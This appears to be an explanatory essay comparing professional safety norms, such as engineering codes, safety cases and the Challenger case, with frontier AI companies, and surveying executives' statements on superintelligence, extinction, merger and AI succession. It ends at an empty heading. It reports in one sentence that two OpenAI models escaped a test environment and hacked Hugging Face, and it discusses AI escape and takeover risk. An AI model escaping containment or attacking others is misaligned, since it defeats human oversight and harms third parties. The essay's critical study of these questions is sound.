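# Safety norms in AI companies and what their leaders say about superintelligence and human obsolescence

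## What AI companies are building and what safety norms other professions follow

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. People who run or work for these firms have said in public that their products may end human primacy, meaning that people would no longer be the most capable or the controlling intelligence on Earth. Some foresee human obsolescence, in which nobody needs people for work or decisions because machines do both better. Some have issued extinction warnings, which are public statements that AI could kill all or nearly all people. Engineers and reactor operators also work with things that can kill the public, and their professions have developed safety rules for that work. Critics argue that the AI companies fall short of those rules and have not asked the people at risk.

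### Superintelligence, alignment and safety frameworks

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, uses nearly the same wording in a petition to halt the development of superintelligence, which CBS News quoted in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* in September 2026. The idea dates back to at least the 1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine". Nobody has built one yet, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it could arrive within one to ten years. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told CBS News that even matching people at all tasks will take years, if not decades.

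Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that same month, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by pursuing superintelligence. A departing employee's accusation is weak evidence of a company's purpose, but some companies have been fairly open about this aim. OpenAI set up a team in 2023 to work out how to control superintelligence, and Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025.

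Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend. This is hard because developers train a modern model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They then test the model to learn how it behaves. A model can score well for reasons nobody intended. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, says that the companies cannot align or control even today's systems, and that later ones will be smarter and harder to understand.

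AI companies set out their safety norms mainly in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on which AI capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives as the leading examples Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, thirteen more developers, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI, agreed to publish their own. The frameworks follow an "if-then" logic. A company tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as finding software vulnerabilities for a criminal gang, and if the model passes a set threshold, safeguards of a set strength must be in place.

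Missing from that scheme, as Campos and colleagues saw it in early 2025, was a stated risk tolerance, meaning a level of risk that the company undertakes never to exceed. They compared aviation, where the regulator and not the manufacturer fixes the figure: less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. No AI developer had then set an explicit tolerance of this kind. Without one, risk can creep upward as models improve while every document stays in order. (Auditors have since scored the companies' frameworks one by one.)

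### Four norms from older professions

A professional safety norm is a rule or shared expectation in a profession about how to prevent harm to the public. The most basic one is that an engineer's duty to the public comes before the duty to an employer. The *Code of Ethics for Engineers* of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States requires faithful service to employers, but its first canon is to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public." Engineers must also keep their public statements objective and truthful, without omitting any material fact, and must disclose any interest they have in a technical matter when they speak about it for an interested party.

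A second norm is the written safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) gives the standard British definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment." The project team starts the safety case at the concept stage and updates it before trials, production and entry into service. The practice grew out of accidents, including the Windscale nuclear fire, the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash (Kelly, *Safety Cases*, 2011). These industries already had safety standards, but a designer could often claim safety just by ticking off the regulator's requirements. A safety case requires the operator to think through the hazards and persuade someone else that the system is safe.

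An organization can produce a safety case without thinking through the risks. Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, described such a case in *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), a speech to the British nuclear industry. He said that fuel could meet pipes at 400 degrees in the bottom of the fuselage, and that the aircraft had a history of fuel leaks going back to the 1970s. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the aircraft's safety case in 2004–5, and the work produced a large amount of paper.

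A third norm is independent review, in which someone who neither built the system nor answers to its builders checks it. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, which the physicist Richard Feynman wrote for the commission investigating the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, describes one part of the shuttle programme where this worked. The flight computers ran more than 250,000 lines of code. After the developers had finished their own checks, a separate group took an adversarial attitude and tested the software as if it were the customer. When that group found an error, everyone treated it as serious and traced its origin. This had happened only about six times. In AI, the equivalent is an independent outside organisation that tests a company's models or reviews its safety practices.

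The last norm is the duty to report concerns and stop work. The NSPE code requires engineers to notify their employer and any other appropriate authority if their judgment is overruled in circumstances that endanger life. If a client insists on plans that break engineering standards, engineers must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project. The norm extends beyond NSPE and the United States. When NSPE compared engineering codes, it found that all but a handful address disclosing concerns to authorities.

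The European Union has begun to write versions of these norms for AI. Its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), gives signatories two days to report their model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying itself out of secure storage), ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers should release a model only when all systemic risks are at acceptable levels. The European Commission notes that the safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Under the chapter's first commitment, in the text published by *AI Act Documents*, each signatory writes its own framework for keeping systemic risks acceptable.

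### Challenger, or how rules fail

Rules of this kind depend on safety culture, the habits and attitudes in an organisation that determine whether people follow safety rules under pressure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) centres on a shared commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals" when safety conflicts with schedule or cost. One of the nine traits it lists is a speak-up culture, where staff feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The NRC had learned the importance of this at the Millstone power station, where workers suffered retaliation for whistleblowing in the 1990s. Attitudes are difficult to inspect, and the NRC reminds operators that the statement is not a regulation.

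The shuttle programme had some form of each norm on paper. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were fit to fly. NASA had safety offices and could impose a launch constraint, a formal finding that a problem was serious enough to justify not launching. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA had known since 1982 that one joint in the booster rockets had no backup, and that the crew could die if its rubber seals, the O-rings, failed. In July 1985, after a seal on an earlier flight was found badly eroded, NASA placed a launch constraint on the flights that followed. The booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it six times in a row. The senior officials who would approve Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint, and it did not appear in the several inches of readiness paperwork.

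The safety offices did not catch this either. The Presidential Commission found that, at the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, the head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware. Nobody there had plotted the trend in anomalies in these seals. There was one in the first nine shuttle flights, but more than half of the flights from the tenth on had them. By then, according to the commission, managers had come to treat the flaw as an acceptable flight risk.

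On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, learned that the temperature at launch the next morning would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had blown past them. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. A NASA manager replied that he was appalled, but said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol asked for a break, which lasted thirty minutes. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who opposed the launch, testified that a senior executive then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his recommendation. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the call. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds into its flight the next day, killing all seven people aboard.

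Lund explained that the burden of proof had been reversed. Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that night it found itself trying to prove that the motor would fail. No such proof was possible. As Feynman told Boisjoly at the hearings, five of the seals did not fail, so an engineer who had "proved" that every seal would fail would have been wrong.

The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched had they known all the facts. On this more charitable reading, the accident was a failure of information. Boisjoly also accepted that managers have the right to hear an engineer out and then decide. But the facts did not reach the top officials because people at several levels waived, softened or did not pass on bad news, and no written rule required them to do otherwise. The accident shows that an organisation can complete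 its safety paperwork and still fail to get a warning to the people in charge, but a single case studied in hindsight cannot show how often that happens.

### Tone at the top

Tone at the top is what senior leaders say about risk and the signal this gives their staff. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* makes it the first indicator of a healthy risk culture, and gives the example of leaders explaining the company's safety framework to employees. Tone matters because it affects whether people speak up. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School said that oppressive hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative keep people quiet about safety. Leaders can lower those barriers by making risk an ordinary topic and by thanking people for bad news as well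 as good.

When a chief executive tells an interviewer how dangerous the company's product is, employees also read the interview and learn which worries are respectable at work, whether or not the executive had employees in mind. Public statements about risk are therefore part of a company's safety practice as well as its publicity.

In his appendix to the Challenger report, Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft engineer who now works on AI standards, notes that the programme ended with two shuttles lost in 135 missions, or 1 in 67.5. Feynman suggested that the managers may have wanted to reassure the government and keep the funds coming, or that they may have believed their number, in which case they were hardly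 talking to their own engineers. Either way, the figure did harm outside NASA because it encouraged ordinary citizens to board the shuttle as if it were an airliner, and a schoolteacher was among the seven people killed on Challenger. He concluded that NASA owed citizens frankness so that they could decide wisely what to support.

The comparison with AI is not exact, because NASA's managers understated the danger, whereas some AI executives have named dangers far larger than any a shuttle engineer had to consider. That frankness meets part of Feynman's demand, but it is unclear what employees conclude when a leader describes a catastrophic risk and the release schedule does not change. The same essay on Challenger says that safety culture must start at the top and hold "in both word and deed", so a leader's statements in an interview are not enough to meet that standard.

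### What does not carry over easily

David Manheim, a researcher on AI policy, argues that safety culture is hard to bring into AI because it usually depends on agreement about the hazards, which the field lacks. A reactor crew knows what a meltdown is and can prepare for it with drills and checklists. AI researchers disagree over whether to worry most about biased decisions, cyberattacks or extinction. Many of the risks are also rare, lie in the future, or fall on people other than the developers, so developers are seldom reminded of them in their daily work. Manheim adds that the field took its habits from universities, where few people expect their research to hurt anyone, and from start-ups, which value speed.

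The published research partly fits this picture. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* describes a review of peer-reviewed AI safety papers up to November 2023, which found that the papers covered very diverse risks and that only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction. But people can study different hazards without disagreeing about them. Others are more hopeful about borrowing norms from other fields. Mark Peters of Battelle, which applies strict frameworks to nuclear and biological work, suggested at the National Academies workshop that AI adapt the methods of nuclear safety. Manheim's objection probably applies more to norms such as safety cases, which need a list of hazards, than to a ban on punishing people who raise concerns, which doesn't.

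Engineering also has licensing rules that AI development lacks. American states register professional engineers, and the NSPE code requires its members to follow the registration laws. A licensed engineer who signs off a dangerous design can lose the right to practise. Most software developers hold no licence, and nobody needs one to train an AI model, so an AI researcher who goes along with a project they object to has no licence to lose. They can complain, refuse or resign, but no professional body will back them if they refuse.

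That makes consent more important. Public consent is the informed agreement of the people exposed to a risk, given directly or through democratic institutions. Professional consent is the willingness of researchers and engineers to do the work, knowing its risks.

Different kinds of evidence answer different questions about these matters. Studies of company texts can show which words the firms choose, but not what anyone believes. Comparing what an executive tells investors, legislators and the public gets a little closer to motive. Audits can show what a company has committed to in writing, and case reports of incidents and dismissals can show whether it kept the commitment when that became hard to do. Surveys and the testimony of people who stayed or left provide evidence about professional consent. Polls measure what the public wants, and experiments test whether a warning changes anyone's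 mind. Whether any of this amounts to consent is a moral question, which no poll or experiment can settle without an argument about what consent requires.

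## What executives have said about the end of human primacy

Leaders of frontier AI companies have talked publicly about the end of human primacy for more than a decade. Someone who says machines will overtake humanity may be predicting it, dreading it or looking forward to it, and critics often don't distinguish between the three. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has done all three at various times, so his statements need especially careful reading.

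### Extinction warnings

In February 2015, several months before OpenAI's founding, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." Lovely, a journalist who has collected technology executives' remarks on the subject, also quotes the lines that follow, in which Altman said that other dangers, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He did not predict that machine intelligence would do so. In January 2023 he described his worst case as "lights out for all of us". In October 2025, according to a list of quotations published by the campaign group ControlAI, an interviewer asked whether he still considered superintelligence the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and he said yes.

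In May 2023 Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence public statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates also signed it. The statement gives no probability, date or remedy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. It is good evidence that the signatories were willing to call the risk serious in public, but it does not commit their companies to any action.

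Other warnings include numerical estimates. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said on a podcast in October 2023 that he saw a 10 to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization." Lovely's fuller quotation shows that this figure combined failures of the AI itself, misuse by people or states, conflict between them, and a society that could not cope, so it was not an estimate of extinction alone. In March 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded xAI, how real the prospect was of killer robots annihilating humanity. Musk said 20%, or maybe 10%, within five to ten years.

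These figures are guesses and aren't comparable to the failure rates that aviation regulators set. In 2011, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg said he didn't know the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI, then offered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

Amodei's longest warning is an essay of about 20,000 words that he published on his personal blog in January 2026. He wrote that AI would "test who we are as a species" and that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", as Kahn reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026). The dangers he lists include biological weapons, AI that escapes human control, mass unemployment and the concentration of wealth and power. But Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, also complains that "some of the least sensible voices" rose to the top of the debate in 2023 and 2024,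 using language reminiscent of religion and demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He fears a catastrophe and thinks the right measures can make it less likely. (Kahn adds that the essay doubles as marketing for Anthropic, which is a question about motive.)

### Executives who dismiss the danger

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train many AI models. In a *New Yorker* profile of November 2023, which Lovely excerpts, the writer told him that a video of a robot sorting blocks had made human obsolescence seem near. "I know how it works, so there's nothing there," Huang said, and compared the technology to a microwave oven. He said he had never worried about it, not once. More recently he called talk of an AI singularity and of conscious machines "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*

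Huang's argument is weaker than his confidence suggests. Developers have to test a model to find out what it will do, which isn't true of a microwave. According to the same profile, he also told an audience that no AI should be able to learn "without a human in the loop". That is a safety rule, which suggests he sees some danger.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), invited Musk to dinner to persuade him that his fears about AI made little sense, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. Zuckerberg brought Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory, and two other colleagues. They told Musk that neural networks were a long way from superintelligence. They said DeepMind's systems could score points in Pong or Space Invaders but were useless elsewhere, and that anyone could shut the game down as easily as a car. Musk replied that AI was improving so fast that it might become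 dangerous before anyone noticed. Metz attributes the Facebook side's points to the group, so it isn't clear which ones LeCun made.

The point about video games is dated, since general-purpose models now write software and prove theorems. The point about the off switch is still disputed. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the industry, says people can "perfectly well shut this stuff off" if they want to. Musk said in February 2026 that it would be foolish to assume there is any way to keep control of something vastly more intelligent than humans.

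Other heads of large technology companies have been relaxed for different reasons. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and that nobody would have built a plane if they had put flight safety first. In 2018, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, because it could bring abundance to poor countries. Four months earlier he had told CBS that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened, and that companies should begin with uses where people are unquestionably in charge.

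### Inevitability and the singularity

One claim is that somebody will build superintelligence whatever anyone decides. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman wrote that the process "probably cannot be stopped", because scientific advances eventually happen if the laws of physics allow them. He added that "superhuman AI is going to happen" unless humanity destroys itself first.

Even if every physically possible technology arrives eventually, this one doesn't have to arrive in a given decade, or before anyone knows how to control it. Altman may have agreed, because he ended the same post by calling for worldwide coordination, which would be pointless if nobody's decisions mattered.

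Altman's tense had changed eight years later, in June 2025, when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return. Altman is mostly hopeful in the post. He endorses superintelligence conditionally, writing that the future "can be vastly better than the present" if developers solve the alignment problem and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

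In July 2026, Sam Altman told the *Relentless* podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity." He expected it to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world", as ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Altman acknowledged on the podcast that questions about safety and jobs were unresolved. But he said the current fight was over "AI authoritarianism or liberty", and that trading liberty for safety had always been a loss in the long term, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*.

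Two other executives made similar claims. Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X, and Hassabis had said in May 2026 that humanity stood at the "foothills of the singularity". Hassabis's wording implies that the singularity is still ahead, so his prediction was more modest than the other two. The phrase alone does not show whether he welcomes it.

It is also unclear what these men are predicting. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the term "singularity" in 2005, expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. ABC News uses the term for the point at which AI can improve itself. Brian Jackson, an industry analyst, told Quiroz-Gutierrez for *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) that the singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, and that the Hugging Face models had done neither. They were pursuing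 a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Altman describes a singularity that happens "bit by bit" while daily life goes on as normal. As Quiroz-Gutierrez observes, each new capability can then count as another sign that the singularity is here, and it is hard to say what would count against it.

### Forecasts of human obsolescence at work

Amodei predicts that AI will eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He made this forecast in his January 2026 essay and at the World Economic Forum in Davos that month. He also expects AI to be as capable as all humans within two years, with a lag while businesses learn to use it. Amodei writes in the essay, as quoted by Lockwood, that AI may be "only 1–2 years away" from autonomously building its own next generation.

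He does not present the job losses as good news, and he proposes ways to make them easier to bear. He wants AI companies to steer their customers towards doing more with the same staff, and governments to tax the new wealth progressively. In the long run, he suggests, companies might go on paying people who are "no longer providing economic value in the traditional sense", which is a fair description of human obsolescence.

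Amodei's record as a forecaster is mixed. Early in 2025 he said that AI would be writing up to 90% of code within six to nine months. According to Kahn, this proved largely true inside Anthropic, but the share in most other businesses was about 20 to 40% a year later. Amodei judged the technology well but overestimated how quickly other firms would adopt it, and his jobs forecast depends on both the technology and its adoption.

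*AI's big messaging pivot*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, explains that Amodei believes he is sounding an alarm because Anthropic seems to regard AI progress as inevitable. Most people probably think society can choose whether to build AI, so his warnings may sound to them like threats from the man building it.

Altman's statements about work have varied over the years. According to Noahpinion, he warned of "a new idle class" in 2014, wrote in 2021 that the price of many kinds of labour would "fall toward zero", and said in 2024 that he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do". In *The Gentle Singularity* he predicted that whole classes of jobs would disappear but that people would find new things to do and want. In May 2026 he told a bank's conference in Sydney that he had expected far more white-collar jobs to have gone by then and was "delighted to be wrong", as Small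 reported in *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (2026). This remark corrected his view of the pace of change so far and did not address the long run.

Two months earlier, he had said that the cognitive capacity inside data centres might exceed that of all the people outside them by late 2028. Fortune (2026) reported that he also foresaw chief executives, presidents and top scientists becoming unable to do their jobs without relying heavily on AI. This forecast goes further than unemployment, because a president who stays in office but cannot decide anything without a machine has lost some of the control that human primacy implies.

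Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, is more optimistic. It wrote in October 2025 that full automation would probably push wages below what a person needs to survive, but that most people would still be vastly better off because of income from investments and pensions, an argument that gives people who have neither little reason to expect the same.

### Promises that people will stay in charge

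On 1 May 2026 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. He called fears about jobs "likely long-term wrong" and said people who did not want to work hard would not have to, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*. The week before, he had written in *Our principles* (2026) that AI would give people "more capability and agency", but that a good outcome was not guaranteed.

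The promise is a statement of intent rather than a forecast. Even if OpenAI sincerely wants to build tools, its customers could still use them to replace their staff.

In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a longer version, a plan called *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want," they wrote. They thought this would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that a key long-term role for people would be "deciding what is worth doing". They also backed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. Yet the first of the plan's three goals for the company is an automated AI researcher, and they expected AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research, alongside its staff, by March 2028.

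These positions are compatible if people choose the goals and machines do the work. But choosing goals well takes knowledge, and if Altman is right that leaders will soon be unable to function without AI, they will also be getting advice from it on what is worth doing.

In September 2026, responding to calls to pace AI development, Altman said he was "unapologetically on Team Humanity". He warned against losing control of powerful systems and against concentrating them in a few hands, but said that pacing did not mean stopping (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

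Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, bluntly rejected human obsolescence in a post on X on 22 November 2026. Days earlier, a mathematician at Anthropic had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. Wang took the proof as a sign that a lack of raw intelligence no longer limited AI. He argued that models would soon be able to automate all of AI research, and he questioned whether people could control a system a thousand times more capable than they are. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes him as saying that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He wanted a technology that gives all people more agency.

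Wang also called it "lazy thinking" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only remaining problem is how to build it safely. This seems to contradict his opening words, "Superintelligence is arriving", unless he meant that it is arriving on the industry's present course, which can change. He said that a good future probably required the whole industry to leave its "default path".

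Wang, who predicts superintelligence and fears a handover, runs Meta Superintelligence Labs. He did not say what Meta itself would do differently. Common Dreams quotes Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, who agreed with the main point of Wang's post but noted that Wang had not offered to slow or stop Meta's work, or asked the government to intervene.

### Hopes of merging with machines

In August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence, but that this unfortunately looked increasingly probable. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the operating system. Critics sometimes cite the comparison as though Musk were recommending a role he hoped humans would not have.

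Altman picked up the metaphor in *The Merge*. He guessed that people could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into an evolutionary side branch, or work out what a successful merger looks like. He called a merger "probably our best-case scenario". He argued that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be, but that people and AI need not fight if they become "one team".

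This is an odd argument for peace, because humans already belong to a single species and regularly fight each other. Merging humans with AI would prevent conflict only if the merged beings wanted compatible things. The argument also assumes that AI would want to dominate, which is disputed.

Altman's descriptions of a merger vary widely. In 2016 he told *The New Yorker* that the "full-on-crazy version" was uploading human brains to the cloud, and added, "I'd love that." In 2017 he thought the merger had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He said it might involve electrodes in the brain, or just becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He later signed up with Nectome, a start-up that proposed to preserve customers' brains for uploading after death. In 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly" and that at least some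 people would probably decide to "plug in".

### The succession view

The succession view holds that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Its best-known advocate is Richard Sutton, a machine learning pioneer who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In September 2023 he endorsed this outcome and called it inevitable, saying that people should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI."

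Sutton later gave his reasons to *The Wall Street Journal*, according to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. He compared creating AI to having children, and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off for misbehaving. He saw nothing sacred about human beings, since most species go extinct. He said that replacing people would be acceptable if they were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could", but he did not say that they are doing so now.

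Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur and market researcher, wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor", a posthuman mind so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it govern in their place and decide the future of life. In June 2025 he held a symposium on the idea at a San Francisco mansion and said that researchers from all the top Western laboratories attended. The same month, Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, wrote that human extinction caused by AI would be bad for the people alive at the time but "not a total moral catastrophe", because moral value would continue in artificial minds.

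These views share the premise that moral importance depends on a quality such as intelligence or the capacity for a good life, not on species. If machines come to have more of that quality, a world of machines could be better than a human one. Opponents can reject the premise and say that people are entitled to care about their own kind, as parents care about their own children. Or they can accept it but doubt that anyone knows which machines, if any, have experiences. If the successors felt nothing, people would have given up the world for no benefit to anyone.

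The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in his book *Life 3.0* that Larry Page, the co-founder and former chief executive of Google, argued at a party in 2015 that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Lovely, citing several unnamed sources, says Page has dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense".

This list is short. Sutton and Faggella don't run AI companies, Page no longer runs Google, and Mechanize is not a frontier company. None of the current leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has endorsed succession in the statements covered here, and several have warned against it. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says he meets AI researchers who think people should get out of the way, told the *Journal* that "the number of people who hold that belief is small", but that they hold positions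 of great influence.

The philosopher Émile Torres disagrees, and claims in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025) that the view is closer to the mainstream in Silicon Valley than to the fringe. Some of Torres's evidence is thin. Torres cites the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated at length when an interviewer asked if the human race should survive, but then said yes. Torres also cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that he would trade humanity for benevolent superintelligences if there were no other way to get them. But Yudkowsky is among the most insistent critics of the race to build superintelligence, because he expects it to kill everyone.

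### Is Altman's merger extinction by another name?

Torres counts Altman among the "pro-extinctionists". In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), Torres contrasts Altman's promise of tools that do not replace people with his older hopes of a merger, and argues that a merger would replace them. Torres gives the argument in more detail in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*. Altman sees two futures, one in which people die out and one in which they merge with AI, and he calls the merger the best case. Torres reasons that friendship with a chatbot is not a merger and that an AI cannot become a biological human, so people would have to become digital. Because digital minds would be a new species, Torres concludes that *Homo sapiens* would vanish in both futures.

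Altman's words do not support all of this. He listed several kinds of merger and called uploading the crazy one. In *The Gentle Singularity* he expected that "many people will choose to live their lives in much the same way". His 2016 remark about enslavement concerned a future in which no merger takes place, and he gave it as the reason to want one. Torres, however, writes that Altman thinks AI will enslave those who decline to merge. At the end of the 2026 essay, Torres says that enslavement followed by elimination is Altman's "best-case scenario", but Altman used that phrase for the way to escape such a fate.

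The objection has more force against uploading. Torres points out that a computer could run two copies of an uploaded mind. If one were deleted and the other kept running, the original person would be both dead and alive, which is impossible, so an upload cannot be the person. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci calls uploading a technologically sophisticated form of suicide. Philosophers still argue about personal identity, and some would accept a copy with the right memories as a survivor. But if Pigliucci is right, uploading everybody would kill them all and leave replacements, even if it were done with good intentions. The same objection does not apply to a person with electrodes in their brain.

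Torres is also right that the word "human" can hide a disagreement. Some philosophers use it for our species and any descendants of comparable moral standing, including machines. By that definition, *Homo sapiens* could die out without "human extinction" if such descendants survived. Torres calls the loss of the species "terminal extinction" and its loss without successors "final extinction". An executive who promises to prevent human extinction should be able to say which they mean.

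Altman's defenders can reply that people who willingly change are not being replaced. Someone who accepts one implant and later another still exists afterward and can judge whether it was a good idea. Torres' own ethics leaves room for this reply. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) defends, with some qualifications, the view that extinction is bad only insofar as it causes suffering or cuts lives short. Torres sees nothing bad in humanity fading away because everyone freely chose not to have children. It is hard to see why it would be worse for humanity to freely change into something else, with nobody dying early.

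The reply depends on the word "freely", and Altman's position is weaker there. In 2017 he argued that the alternative to merging was conflict with a rival for dominance. Kurzweil has said that those who choose not to upgrade themselves "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". People who merge because they expect to lose everything otherwise have little choice, especially if the companies offering the merger also built the rival. Torres adds that billionaires would keep the technology for themselves, but this is speculation, and Altman says he wants superintelligence to be cheap and widely available.

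The charge therefore doesn't accurately describe what Altman has said. It holds for universal uploading if uploads are not the people they copy. The only objection left to milder mergers is about consent, and it would apply even if the species survived.

### Selected quotations and second-hand remarks

In 2015 Altman said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but sources differ on the date and exact wording. ControlAI dates the remark to July and Lovely to June. ControlAI quotes him as saying that AI will "probably, most likely, lead to the end of the world", while in Torres' version it will "most likely sort of lead" to it. All agree he added that there would be great companies in the meantime. The words "sort of" make some difference, and his tone of voice could have made the remark a joke. It is the most frequently repeated sentence in this debate, but it may not be meant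 to be taken literally.

Sources also disagree about when Musk posted about the singularity. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the post as a response to news that included the Hugging Face incident, which came days before Altman's podcast. The Week dates the post to a few weeks before Altman spoke.

The evidence for Page's views is less direct. Tegmark recalled a conversation at a party, a *Wall Street Journal* essayist took the story from Tegmark's book, and Landymore took it from the essayist. The sources for Page's private remarks about "sentimental nonsense" are anonymous. Several independent accounts agree, but none cites anything Page wrote, and a provocative argument at a party may not reflect a settled belief.

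People who collect these quotations also choose which ones to include. ControlAI campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence, and its entries for Altman include "lights out" but omit a late 2023 interview in which he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." Lovely gathered his quotations after writing about whether the AI doomsday story was a Big Tech conspiracy, and he focused on Big Tech leaders, whose views he considered underreported. Both lists are useful, but a reader who saw only one would get the wrong idea of what the industry thinks.

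A list of quotations leaves out executives who keep quiet. Sergey Brin, who founded Google with Larry Page, appears to have said nothing in public about extinction by AI, according to Lovely. Readers can't tell from such a list how many executives privately agree with Page, or how many think the subject is nonsense and see no advantage in saying so.

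## Studies of the language companies use

Discourse analysis is meant to replace personal choice in collecting quotations with a procedure. The researcher picks a set of texts, ideally by a stated rule, and attaches labels called codes to sentences or passages with a particular function, such as admitting a risk or promising prosperity. The researcher then looks for codes that recur or appear together. Thematic coding is a simpler, related method that sorts passages by the idea they express. Researchers using critical discourse analysis also ask whose power a way of talking supports. The researcher still has to use judgement at every step, in deciding which texts to include, what the codes are and whether a code applies to a given sentence.

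### From sentences to a score

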